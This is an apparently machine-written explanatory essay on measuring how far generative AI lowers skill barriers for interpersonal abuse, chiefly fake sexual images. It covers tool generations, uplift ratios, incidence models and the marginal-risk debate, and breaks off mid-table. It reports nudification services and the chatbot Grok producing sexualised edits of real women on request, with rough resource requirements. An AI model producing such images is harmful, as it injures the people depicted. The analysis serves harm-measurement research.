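# Measuring how generative AI lowers skill barriers for interpersonal abuse

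## Interpersonal abuse and the AI tools used in it

Interpersonal abuse is harm that one person, or a small group, aims at a particular individual for personal reasons. It includes sexual humiliation, stalking, harassment, threats and the control of a partner or relative. Since 2017, people have used generative AI, software that produces images, text, speech or video on request, to commit such abuse, mainly by making fake sexual images of real people. Many researchers think the software lowers the skill barrier, meaning the knowledge and practice a person needs before an attempt can succeed. How much additional abuse has resulted is a separate question that is harder to measure.

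The idea of interpersonal abuse follows a distinction that the World Health Organization (WHO) drew in 2002. Butchart, in *Violence and Public Health*, explains that the WHO sorts violence by who commits it: people against themselves, individuals or small groups against others (interpersonal), and larger groups such as states (collective). The definition includes threats as well as acts, and psychological harm as well as injury, so a fake photograph can qualify without any physical contact. *Tracking Interpersonal Violence*, a review of hospital cases, puts militias, terrorist groups and organised political factions in the collective category. *Civil war recurrence and postwar violence* describes interpersonal violence as committed by people who pursue personal goals or emotions, alone or with a few friends. The WHO's interpersonal category is wider than interpersonal abuse because it includes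 random attacks by strangers, as *Interpersonal violence and mental health* notes, whereas an abuser targets a particular person.

A second definition is based on the means used to commit abuse. UN Women's *Digital abuse, trolling, stalking, and other forms of technology-facilitated violence against women* includes any act "committed, assisted, aggravated, or amplified" by digital tools. This breadth suits support services, which have to help victims whatever part the technology played, but it is less suited to measurement because it groups acts that were impossible without the technology with acts that the technology made slightly worse.

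### The personally motivated offender

Security researchers have mostly overlooked attackers who are close to their victims. In *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, Levy and Schneier (2020) list the usual attackers as companies that track users, criminals seeking data, government agencies and hackers seeking amusement. They contrast these with "intimate threats", which come from a spouse, parent, child or friend. They cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. The analyses covered 29 kinds of attacker in total, but domestic abusers hardly appeared in them.

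Skill is the plainest difference. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) drew on focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York and interviews with 50 professionals who help them. It catalogued 27 types of attack, many of them technically simple. A common type of abuser was the "UI-bound" (user interface-bound) adversary, who gets into the victim's phone or account and then uses the same menus as anyone else. Other abusers installed a ready-made spying app. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026), on connected health devices, suggests that mainstream security planning has left such people out because their methods are so simple.

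An abuser's closeness to the victim often makes up for a lack of technical skill. A former partner may know the answers to the victim's security questions, pay the phone bill and have real intimate photographs. Someone who already has such photographs can humiliate the victim without an image generator, which matters when assessing the effect of AI. A classmate or colleague usually has only what the victim has posted publicly.

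Potential offenders of this kind are also numerous. In a survey that Levy and Schneier cite, 31% of participants admitted to looking through another person's phone without permission in the past year. Snooping is milder than most abuse, but the figure gives some idea of how many ordinary people will do something wrong when it is easy. Hutchings, in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, goes further and treats abuse as something any user might do. On this view, people start and stop offending as their circumstances change, including their access to technology and opportunities, and the end of a relationship can trigger it.

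Abusers vary more in persistence than the stereotype of the stalker suggests. Levy and Schneier argue that jealousy, obsession or the wish for control disrupts the usual calculation of whether an attack is worth the effort. Schneier recalls that as a child with nothing better to do, he opened a four-digit padlock at home by trying one combination after another, a task a burglar would have abandoned. Other offenders have much weaker motives. The criminologist Asher Flynn and colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims of sexual deepfake abuse in Australia. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* lists the motives they found as money, curiosity, the wish to cause harm and the approval of peers. One man recalled that his friends were awed and asked how he had done it. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, but they show that some offenders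 were merely curious or showing off. It is reasonable to expect that a difficult tool would deter more of these offenders than of the obsessed.

Personally motivated offenders target a specific person, or one of a few, and won't switch to an easier stranger as an extortion ring can when a target does not answer. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from a request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Most posts requested fake sexual images, and the posters often described the women in them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates. This kind of abuse overlaps with organised crime. Sexual extortion, or "sextortion", can be committed by a classmate or a gang, and many of the people who sell fake images or run the services that make them do it for money. These sellers are relevant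 here because they supply unskilled offenders.

### Four generations of image tools

Sexual forgery is much older than AI. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro trace it from caricatures through darkroom composites, in which a photographer combined parts of several pictures, to mass-market editing programs such as Adobe Photoshop. Making a convincing image by hand took practice, because the maker had to match skin, light and posture. Some people who lacked that practice could still get images from others. Users on the 4chan board asked strangers to make them in Photoshop before they began asking for AI versions.

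The second generation began with face-swap software, which learns a person's features from many pictures and then paints them over another face. In December 2017, Reddit users were putting famous women's faces on the bodies of pornographic performers (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). The early programs took considerable expertise to use and gave uneven results, so users gathered in forums to teach one another. Reddit banned its forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, and many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a dedicated site that closed in May 2025. Some early tools had simple interfaces, including a 2019 "undressing" app with more than 95,000 active users. The app could produce only female bodies because its developer had trained it on pictures of women.

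The third generation uses diffusion models, which spread in the early 2020s. Developers train these models to predict and remove random noise added to pictures. To make a new picture, a model starts from noise alone and removes it in steps, guided by a written description or an existing photograph. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model produces. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run and alter the model without the developer seeing what they do with it.

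A model of this kind contains little information about a private individual, but a fine-tuned adapter can supply it. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains on pictures of one style, object or person while the large model stays unchanged. When loaded with the model, it steers the output towards that subject. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) point out in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that the need for about twenty clear photographs made celebrities the convenient victims. Training an adapter also took some knowledge, though a person could download one that someone else had made.

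One-step services removed most of what users still had to learn. A nudification service is a website, app or bot that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake sexual image. Ding and colleagues describe a business worth many millions of dollars in which a customer uploads a photograph, such as a yearbook portrait, and has the result within minutes. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) separates a tool, which the user runs and configures, from a service, which a third party manages. The shift from tools to services moved the required skill from the offender to the operator.

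Chatbots inside social platforms shortened the sequence again. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide the older procedure into four steps: finding a capable tool, obtaining a photograph of the target, generating the image in private, and posting it elsewhere. Grok, the chatbot built into the platform X, let a user do all of this in one public reply, which led to a European Commission investigation in early 2026. It also removed a barrier that had little to do with skill, since offenders no longer had to make a separate decision to publish an image after generating it in private.

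The generations of tools overlap. Cui and colleagues found that in early 2026 many requesters on 4chan still lacked the expertise to make images and relied on a small core of providers who had the models, hardware and know-how. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) likewise distinguishes people who request images or resources from people who supply them, and describes nudification apps as the route with a low barrier to entry. The number of images is therefore a poor measure of how many people can make one.

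The tools have also changed who can become a victim. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that abuse that once required a real intimate picture can now begin with an ordinary one. The tools therefore reduce the access an abuser needs as much as the skill. Cui and colleagues report that non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets in their 4chan material, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. An increase is plausible, but its size partly reflects where researchers looked, because MrDeepFakes, a main source for the earlier work, accepted only celebrities as targets.

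### Text and voice tools

Language models can write messages in any tone, keep up a conversation and fill out a false profile, and voice-cloning programs can imitate a person's speech from a recording. Jason Nurse and Lisa Sugiura, writing in *The Conversation* in 2026, list harassment at scale and fake profiles that impersonate the victim among the uses of AI in abuse. They also stress that abusers were already using Bluetooth trackers, smart speakers and ordinary apps. Writing a threatening message never took much skill, so text tools probably help abusers by letting them write more messages, write more fluently and sound like someone else. Voice cloning comes closer to giving an untrained person a new ability.

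### Synthetic image abuse and its names

Synthetic image abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share a fake sexual image of a real person without consent. It is the best-measured case of AI in interpersonal abuse, partly because it leaves files, posts, requests and advertisements that researchers can count. They can also ask about it in a single survey question.

Researchers have not agreed on a name for AI-generated sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. *Image-based sexual abuse* (IBSA) and *non-consensual intimate imagery* (NCII) are umbrella terms that also cover real photographs. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) shows how authors create variants by replacing "intimate" with "explicit", or "imagery" with "media", and then adding a word for the artificial origin. The table lists the names readers are most likely to see.

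| Name | In full | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| NSII | Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery | Fontana and colleagues |
| SNCII | Synthetic non-consensual intimate images | *It Takes a Forum* |
| SNCEI | Synthetic non-consensual explicit imagery | Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro |
| SNEACI | Synthetic non-consensual explicit AI-created imagery | Cui and colleagues |
| AIG-NCII | AI-generated non-consensual intimate images | Ding and colleagues |
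| NCSEI | Non-consensual synthetic explicit imagery | *Traces of Abuse* |
| AI-IBSA | AI-generated image-based sexual abuse | Listed by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro |
| NCID | Non-consensual intimate deepfakes | Listed by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro |

Journalists often write "deepfake pornography". Ding and colleagues explain that activists object to the phrase because "pornography" suggests consent, and "deepfake" on its own also covers non-sexual fakes.

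Some of these differences change how many cases a study counts. Fontana and colleagues include edits that put a person in swimwear or a more revealing outfit. Requests to remove clothing or increase nudity appeared in 42.2% of the abusive conversations they found, so a study limited to explicit images would have counted fewer cases in the same material. Ding and colleagues include threats made for money, which a count of images would miss if the offender never produced one. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* also separates cases by age. It reserves NCII for adults and classes sexual images of anyone under eighteen as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which by some definitions includes images that depict no real child.

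### Prevalence, incidence and baseline

Prevalence is the share of people whom something has affected, either ever or within a stated period. Incidence is the number of new events in a period. Suppose a survey of a school's 1,000 pupils finds 40 who have ever been the subject of a fake sexual image. Lifetime prevalence is 4%. If 15 of them were targets during the past year, one-year prevalence is 1.5%, and if those 15 suffered 20 acts in total, incidence is 20 acts per 1,000 pupils per year. The figures can move in different directions. As long as the same pupils stay at the school, lifetime prevalence cannot fall, even if new acts become rare.

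Authors do not always use the words this way. Fontana and colleagues put the "prevalence" of abusive images at about 3%, meaning the share of some 50,000 conversations in which Grok produced a picture. This figure cannot be compared with a survey result, because one woman may be the target in many of those conversations and most people are in none of them.

The baseline is what the same people could and would have done without generative AI. Suppose that the offenders at the school used AI in all 20 acts. Without it, some of them might have edited a photograph by hand, asked a stranger on a forum to do it, or passed round a real picture. If 8 of the acts would have happened in some such form, then the other 12 happened only because AI was available, and AI may also have made the 8 more realistic or more cruel. Researchers can count the 20 acts with a survey, but they can't observe how many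 would have happened without AI.

Researchers can sometimes estimate such a missing year. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated how a new American law and the closure of MrDeepFakes had affected posting elsewhere by modelling the expected level of posting from other pornographic sections of the same websites. Their baseline excludes the law and the closure, but the image generators are still running in it. The larger question is how much of the abuse that people now commit with AI exists because of AI, and how anyone could know. Answering it requires a baseline without the generators.

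## What marginal uplift means when offenders are many and unskilled

Marginal uplift is the difference AI makes compared with a baseline. Researchers use the phrase for two quantities. *Capability uplift* is the difference between how well a person performs a task with AI and how well the same person would perform it without AI. *Incidence uplift* is the difference between the number of abusive acts, offenders or victims in a given place and year and the number there would have been without generative AI. Experimenters can estimate the baseline for capability uplift by withholding the tool from some participants. The baseline for incidence uplift is much harder to estimate, because nobody can withhold all generative AI tools from part of a country's population.

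A large rise in capability may leave the amount of abuse unchanged. Access to the software does not make someone want to humiliate a colleague, and someone who would have shared a real photograph may share a fake one instead. Abuse can also rise when offenders gain no new capability. A practised editor can already make fake pictures, but if a generator cuts the time for each one from an evening to a minute, he may choose five victims instead of one.

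The word "uplift" adds to the confusion because leading organisations use it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usage. The research institute RAND means any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute means help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the term and has applied it to differences between versions of a model. None of these is a count of offences. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) concluded that the notion is "not well defined" until someone states a threat model, which describes the attacker, the motive and the resources. For a classmate with a phone, a free evening and no budget, the relevant task is to produce a picture that will embarrass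 the victim among people who know her, even if it wouldn't fool an expert.

### The ratio U

The most explicit definition of capability uplift comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They define it as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with an advanced model, beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they measure it as a ratio:

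U = (performance of human with AI) ÷ (performance of human alone)

A value of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to include at least three conditions. In the human-alone condition, participants work without AI but keep web search, documentation and their other usual resources, so that the baseline is not artificially weak. In the AI-alone condition, the system attempts the task by itself. In the third, people work with the AI through the interface they would use in real life.

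The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything. Vaccaro and colleagues define a second ratio, S, which divides the human-with-AI result by the better of the human-alone and AI-alone results. A value above 1 indicates synergy. A nudification service would probably have an S close to 1, because the customer supplies a photograph and the software does the rest. Its U could still be enormous. A low S is still concerning in interpersonal abuse, because it means the offender needs to supply nothing except a target.

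U has no units, which its inventors see as a way to compare very different tasks. But the ratio doesn't show the absolute size of a change. U is 5 whether AI raises the success rate from 1% to 5% or from 20% to 100%. Among 1,000 people who try, the first change produces 40 more successes and the second 800. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If judges rate the realism of fakes from 1 to 10 and the average rises from 2 to 8, U is 4. Numbering the same scale from 0 to 9 changes those averages to 1 and 7, and U becomes 7.

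A baseline of zero, where a person could not have done the task at all, causes more trouble because the formula divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite in this case, call it a "novel-capability flag" and think it deserves the highest level of scrutiny. Their example is a novice who could not synthesise a virus and now can. The flag is useful there because such a novice ought to be very rare, but with fake sexual images it would apply to almost everyone. Suppose one person in 100 can make a convincing fake by hand and 90 can with an app. The group's success rate has risen 90-fold, but 89 people each have an infinite U. If only ten people could make one with a worse app, nine would also have an infinite U, so the flag would not distinguish the two apps.

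### A person who could have paid someone else

Suppose a man who has never edited a photograph wants a fake sexual image of a former partner. He would fail on his own, so his baseline is zero and his U is infinite. But he could have paid someone with the skill, or asked strangers on a forum such as 4chan. Vaccaro and colleagues allow the human-alone group its "existing resources", and list search engines, documents and ordinary software, but do not discuss other people's skills.

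Invented numbers show how much that choice matters. If the man had a 60% chance of getting a usable picture by paying for it, and has a 90% chance with an app, his U is 1.5. Both values are correct, but infinity measures the increase in his ability to *make* a fake, while 1.5 measures the increase in his ability to *obtain* one. The picture harms the victim whoever made it, so the ability to obtain one is more closely related to the harm.

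But the ratio of 1.5 understates what the app changed. To use an editor, the man has to find one, pay them, hand over his former partner's photograph and let a stranger know what he is doing. Any of these obstacles might stop him, though none is a matter of skill. Suppose there is a 4% chance that he would go through with hiring an editor and a 20% chance that he would use a free app. His chance of ending up with a fake is 2.4% without AI (4% × 60%) and 18% with it (20% × 90%), a ratio of 7.5. Of the three figures, only 7.5 measures the change in the likelihood of abuse, and it depends on what he would choose to do, which no test of skill can measure.

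The choice of baseline can also determine an experiment's result. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that if most of the control group can finish the task, a study cannot detect uplift even when it occurs. A study that let its control group hire an editor might find that an app added little, while one that forbade outside help would find a huge effect, even where hiring an editor was common. It would be sensible to report both results and say which one allows outside help.

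### Incidence as a product

Incidence depends on several quantities at once, and a simple way to write it is:

N = W × a × s × v

Here W is the number of people willing to abuse someone if they had the means, a is the share of them who are able to, s is the share of those able who act, and v is the average number of victims per active offender. N counts offender-victim pairs, so a woman whom two men target separately counts twice.

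Risk analysts already use formulas of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They estimate each factor without AI and then with it. They count attackers and attempts per attacker separately because AI might attract more people and also let each of them work faster.

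Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the models for seven of them, current AI increased the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the set. These results are estimates from experts and from language models imitating experts, not observations of crime, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one scenario, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. That makes AI's effect on unskilled offending harder to estimate, since most of the change there is likely to be in those quantities.

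Because N is a product, a 90-fold rise in a raises N 90-fold if nothing else changes. But the other factors usually change too, because the people who gain an ability from AI differ from those who had it before. Anyone who learned photo editing to humiliate a former partner had already shown determination. The people who gain the ability from AI include many who are only mildly curious, so a smaller share of this group will probably act. The number of people willing to act may also change, for instance if advertisements or friends make the idea seem normal. Many people who could not make a fake could already abuse someone in another way.

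All numbers in this example are invented. A region has 20,000 people who are willing to humiliate someone sexually if they have the means. Without AI, 1% of them can make a convincing fake, and half of those do. With AI, 90% can, and 30% of those do.

| Invented figures for one year | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People willing | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| People able to make a fake | 200 | 18,000 | 90 |
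| People who make one | 100 | 5,400 | 54 |
| People who abuse by any means | 3,200 | 6,400 | 2 |

The last row includes 3,100 people who, without AI, would have commissioned a fake, shared a real photograph or used another method. With AI, 1,000 people still use only those methods. AI has therefore increased the ability to make fakes 90-fold, the number of people making them 54-fold and the number of abusers twofold.

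The product formula gives the same twofold increase if "able" means able to abuse by any method. Suppose 16,000 of the 20,000 already had a usable method and 20% of them acted, for a total of 3,200 offenders. With AI, all 20,000 have a method and 32% act, for a total of 6,400. The share able grows by a factor of 1.25 and the share acting by 1.6. On these figures, most of the increase comes from people who could have abused someone before but did not find it worth the trouble. A test of photo-editing skill would detect the factor of 90 but not the factors of 1.25 and 1.6.

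### New offenders, more victims and worse harm

AI may increase abuse by bringing in new offenders, leading existing offenders to choose more victims, or making the harm to each victim worse. The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues combine the first two as "volume uplift", the increase in the number of attacks. The two are worth separating in interpersonal abuse because deterring a curious beginner requires a different response from restraining a man who has already harassed several women.

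To continue the example, suppose the original 3,200 offenders averaged 1.25 victims each, or 4,000 cases. With AI, the same people average 1.5 victims each, or 4,800 cases. The 3,200 new offenders are less committed and have one victim each. The total is 8,000 cases among 6,400 offenders, which is again 1.25 per offender. A researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that AI had not led anyone to choose more victims, because the new offenders offset the increase among the original group.

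Harm per victim is the hardest of the three to quantify. Suppose a typical case without AI scores 10 points of harm. With AI, the original offenders' cases score 12 because the pictures are more explicit, and new offenders' cases score 6 because many of these offenders show the image to only a few friends. Total harm rises from 40,000 points to 76,800. The new offenders add 19,200 points, the extra victims of the original offenders add 9,600, and the worsening of cases that would have happened anyway adds 8,000. New offenders thus account for 80% of the additional cases but only about half of the additional harm. Researchers who count only cases will arrive at the 80% figure and may mistake it for the new offenders' share of the additional harm.

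### AI-involved and AI-caused abuse

Abuse is AI-involved if the offender used AI at some step, and AI-caused if it would not have happened without AI. In the example, 5,400 offenders used AI. If nobody gave up abuse when AI arrived, 2,200 of them would have offended by other means, which is substitution, and the other 3,200 offended because of AI. Counting offenders from surveys or police files that record whether AI was used would give 5,400, overstating the effect by more than two-thirds.

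Counting only new offenders would understate AI's effect, because it would leave out the original group's 800 extra cases. AI caused those too, even though the people responsible were already offenders. Substitution also does harm if the new method makes the abuse worse, as it did in the example. A victim in a switched case may have good reason to say that AI injured her, even though she would have been a victim anyway.

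Marginal uplift also depends on which AI tools the baseline removes. If three apps could each have produced the same picture, the offender would have managed without any one of them, and each company could claim that its product caused nothing. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem in connection with legal liability and mentions intimate images as a possible case. It draws a comparison with a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine made the difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable. The problem doesn't affect estimates of incidence uplift if the baseline removes generative AI as a whole, but it does affect estimates of how much abuse a particular app has caused.

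### A few experts and many amateurs

Much of the thinking about AI uplift was developed for dangers other than interpersonal abuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that its members' safety frameworks usually focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that formal limits on risk may be especially warranted where a single event could cause large-scale harm. The standard example is a biological attack, where the main question is whether anyone succeeds.

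If several groups try independently, with chances of success q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). Suppose one expert group has a 5% chance and 1,000 amateurs each have a one-in-a-million chance. Together, the amateurs add about a tenth of a percentage point. An analyst can reasonably concentrate on the experts unless AI raises some amateurs' chances to near the experts' level, which is the worry behind most uplift studies in biology.

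The expected harm from interpersonal abuse is the chance that each potential offender acts, multiplied by the number of victims and the harm to each, then added up across all potential offenders. In the invented region, the 100 most skilled people could supply at most 100 of the 6,400 offenders, so the total depends on what thousands of ordinary people do. Vaccaro and colleagues write that research on malicious uses should look at the worst-case uplift for determined attackers, whereas research on benign uses looks at the average improvement for typical users. That division does not suit image abuse, because the typical user is the attacker.

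A safeguard can therefore look useless by one standard and valuable by the other. A filter that stops all but the most persistent tenth of willing people would be a failure if the danger were a pandemic, but it might prevent a large part of the abuse if applied to nudification. It would probably prevent less than 90%, because the people who get around it are also the most likely to offend, and some of those it stops would go back to older methods.

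Harm spread across many people also attracts less attention than a disaster. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that a decisive event gives people something concrete to discuss, while harm that builds up through many uses may have no equally recognisable focal point. The paper treats the study of decisive events and the study of accumulated harm as approaches that can be combined. They should be combined for interpersonal abuse, because some cases are far worse than others and an average can hide a small group of victims whom one obsessive person has pursued for years.

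### The marginal-risk framework and its critics

Judging AI by what it adds became prominent in a dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Bommasani, Kapoor and others used a policy brief to invite people to consider the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or older technology. Transport regulators had used a similar idea earlier. Under a European principle known as GAMAB, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

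In February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the full framework in six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk that already exists without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the additional risk, considers how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In July 2024, a report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, took up the idea and assessed open models by the risks they added to those of closed models and other existing technology.

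Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves, the automated search for software flaws and fake intimate images. They judged the marginal risk low in the first, partly because attackers already had good tools. For images, they acknowledged a substantial baseline, since Photoshop was available and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women. They still found a considerable marginal risk, because people could tune open models to depict a specific person and non-experts could then use the tuned models far more easily than Photoshop. The argument is convincing about capability but weaker as evidence of incidence. It rests on the volume of images made with open models and on individual incidents, which show that abuse involved AI but not how many of the offenders would otherwise have used something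 else.

Critics object that a high baseline can excuse almost any increase. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post about companies building advanced AI, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is not normally an acceptable excuse for endangering people. It adds that a developer can make each marginal increase look small by advancing in smaller steps. The same arithmetic applies to abuse. If ten successive apps each raise the number of offenders by about 7% from the level just before their release, the number doubles, even though every developer can truthfully report a minor effect.

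*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and notes that companies have no shared baseline. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Some of those frameworks would let a company relax its safeguards if a rival had already released an equally capable product with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues explain that this would leave the amount of misuse unchanged only if bad actors knew about the rival's product, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. An organised criminal might meet the first two conditions, but a bored teenager is less likely to, because he may never have heard of a nudification bot and may use the same function only when it appears in an app he already has.

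The usual reply is that these faults come from the choice of baseline and that the comparison itself is sound. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that measuring each model against existing ones could let the overall risk grow exponentially. A fixed baseline without AI would show that the ten small steps add up to a doubling.

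Absolute numbers help as well. Koessler and colleagues' sample threshold is a limit in percentage points, which a high starting level does not shrink as it does a ratio. In the invented region, the twofold rise means 3,200 additional offenders, though it sounds modest beside a 90-fold one. The harm they cause is no smaller because 3,200 others were already offending. How much of an increase society should accept is a separate question. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that their framework is not a complete basis for deciding whether to release a model.

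I find the reply persuasive in principle, but a baseline without AI is harder to fix for sexual images than for most other risks.

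## What a skill barrier is and how to measure one

A baseline for fake sexual images depends on who could have made them without AI and what stopped everyone else. Many people lacked the skill, others lacked money, software, a suitable photograph or time, and some held back out of fear or conscience. AI has changed several of these obstacles at once, so attributing every change to skill will overestimate how far the skill barrier has fallen.

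### Skill and the other barriers

One way to isolate the skill barrier is to imagine giving someone everything except skill: money, a working tool, a photograph of the target, a few free hours and a guarantee that nobody will find out. If he tries and still cannot produce a convincing image, he lacks skill, but if he succeeds, something else was stopping him before.

Money is hard to separate from skill because it can buy other people's skill. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024 for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). One charged $20 for an image that a hired "expert" made to order. The other 19 used software and charged an average of $0.31 per image. A customer with $20 and no training could get an image either way, so automation lowered the price but not the skill required, which was already close to none. Paying can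 also take knowledge. Five of the sites accepted only cryptocurrency, which might stop a teenager who had the money but had never used cryptocurrency.

Access can change while skill stays the same. Of the 24 nudification websites that Gibson and colleagues first identified, four were no longer accessible by July 2024. Customers of those sites knew as much as before but had lost their tool. Someone who could get another tool if he knew where to look is harder to classify. He lacks knowledge, so this belongs to the skill barrier, even though a friend can tell him where to look in one message. *It Takes a Forum* reports a Reddit exchange in which a user asked what had happened to an app that had disappeared, and another replied with a link to an alternative.

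Time overlaps with skill because people can use time to learn. Someone who lacks a skill on Friday may have it by Monday after a weekend of tutorials. It makes sense to count hours spent learning as part of the skill barrier and to count hours spent waiting for a computer separately. Cui and colleagues found a guide to video generation that cut the wait for a short clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to five, but users had to learn more to benefit from it.

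Fear of being caught is easy to confuse with a lack of skill when an offender doesn't know how to hide. Suppose a man can make a fake in a minute but will share it only if nobody can trace it to him. He lacks a skill if he doesn't know how to stay anonymous, but if he knows how and is still afraid, the law or the likely reaction of other people is deterring him. *It Takes a Forum* describes some long-standing 4chan users who had plenty of skill but still moved their more extreme material to private groups, citing American legislation.

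Conscience is the hardest barrier to observe, because it can weaken just as a tool becomes easier to use. An article by Gibson's team for USENIX, a computing association, describes a nudification site that advertises more than 100,000 daily users, which makes the practice look normal. That figure may reassure a visitor who had thought the practice wrong, and he may upload a photograph. He would then be a new offender using an easy tool, but he might have refused an equally easy one without that reassurance. Only seven of the 20 sites in the team's sample mentioned the depicted person's consent outside their terms of service.

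### Crime scripts and the four steps

A crime script is a list of the steps an offence requires, from preparation to aftermath. The criminologist Derek Cornish proposed the method in 1994, borrowing the idea from psychologists who had described the learned sequences people follow in routine situations, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. An analyst writes down the steps, notes what each one demands, and looks for the step that a safeguard would make harder or a new tool has made easier.

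The four steps in Fontana and colleagues' account of synthetic image abuse work as a short crime script, and each step demands something different.

- **Getting a tool** takes some knowledge of what exists, and sometimes money.
- **Getting a photograph** depends mostly on access, which a classmate or former partner usually has.
- **Generating the image** used to take the most skill.
- **Distributing it** takes almost none, since anyone can forward a picture, but it takes nerve and exposes the offender to discovery.

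An image tool built into a social platform, such as Grok on X, combines these steps. Users no longer need the small amount of skill it takes to find a program and move files between services. The tool also removes the pause before publishing, which could deter people through conscience and fear rather than lack of skill.

The merged route makes an offender's request public under an account name, so someone who is afraid of being identified may prefer an older, private tool. X later limited image generation to paying users. Lefkowitz (2026), in an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, argued that this earned money from the feature without addressing the risk. The change raised the cost of generating images but not the skill required.

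The four steps are too few for some offences because they leave out the choice of a target and what the offender does afterwards, such as denying the act or demanding money. A person who makes a fake and threatens to publish it has harmed the victim without reaching the fourth step. Someone who forwards a fake that a friend made takes part only in the fourth step and needs no skill.

### What each generation of tools demands

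Evidence about the early face-swap programs comes mainly from the forums where people discussed them. NYU's *Studying the online deepfake community* summarises research by Timmerman and colleagues (2023) on Reddit's deepfake forum and MrDeepFakes. Most of the discussion was about technical details, and members also listed "facesets", collections of pictures of one person's face that others could use. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the trade in fakes on MrDeepFakes and users' discussions of how to make them. Cui and colleagues conclude from both studies that only a few skilled people could make fakes with these programs. Others could pay for a custom fake on MrDeepFakes. Forum discussions are indirect evidence of difficulty, because people who find a program easy have little reason to ask about it.

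Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* They gave students two hours to make a harmless fake video of a member of the research team. When the students could use any tool they liked, 9 of 39 succeeded.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) is the source of the figures that other researchers repeat most often for diffusion models. It reported that someone could adapt a model to a particular person with as few as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory (the memory on a computer's graphics card, which limits the size of model it can run). Hawkins and colleagues did not test these figures. They took the number of photographs from model descriptions and a guide, and the other two figures from tutorials, one of which advertised the 15 minutes. Some of the most popular models had used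 about 200 photographs.

Cui and colleagues report that by early 2026 one photograph was enough, and a common image model needed 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Video still needed 24 gigabytes, which they describe as out of reach for many users.

| Tool, with date of the figures | Photographs of the target | Hardware | Money | Time | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand, before 2017 | One or more | Ordinary computer | Price of the software | No measurement | Practice in matching skin, light and posture |
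| Face-swap and similar programs, 2017–2023 | Many, or video footage | Graphics card, owned or borrowed online | Often free | Under two hours for 9 of 39 students (Mehta and colleagues) | Choosing a program, running it and fixing errors |
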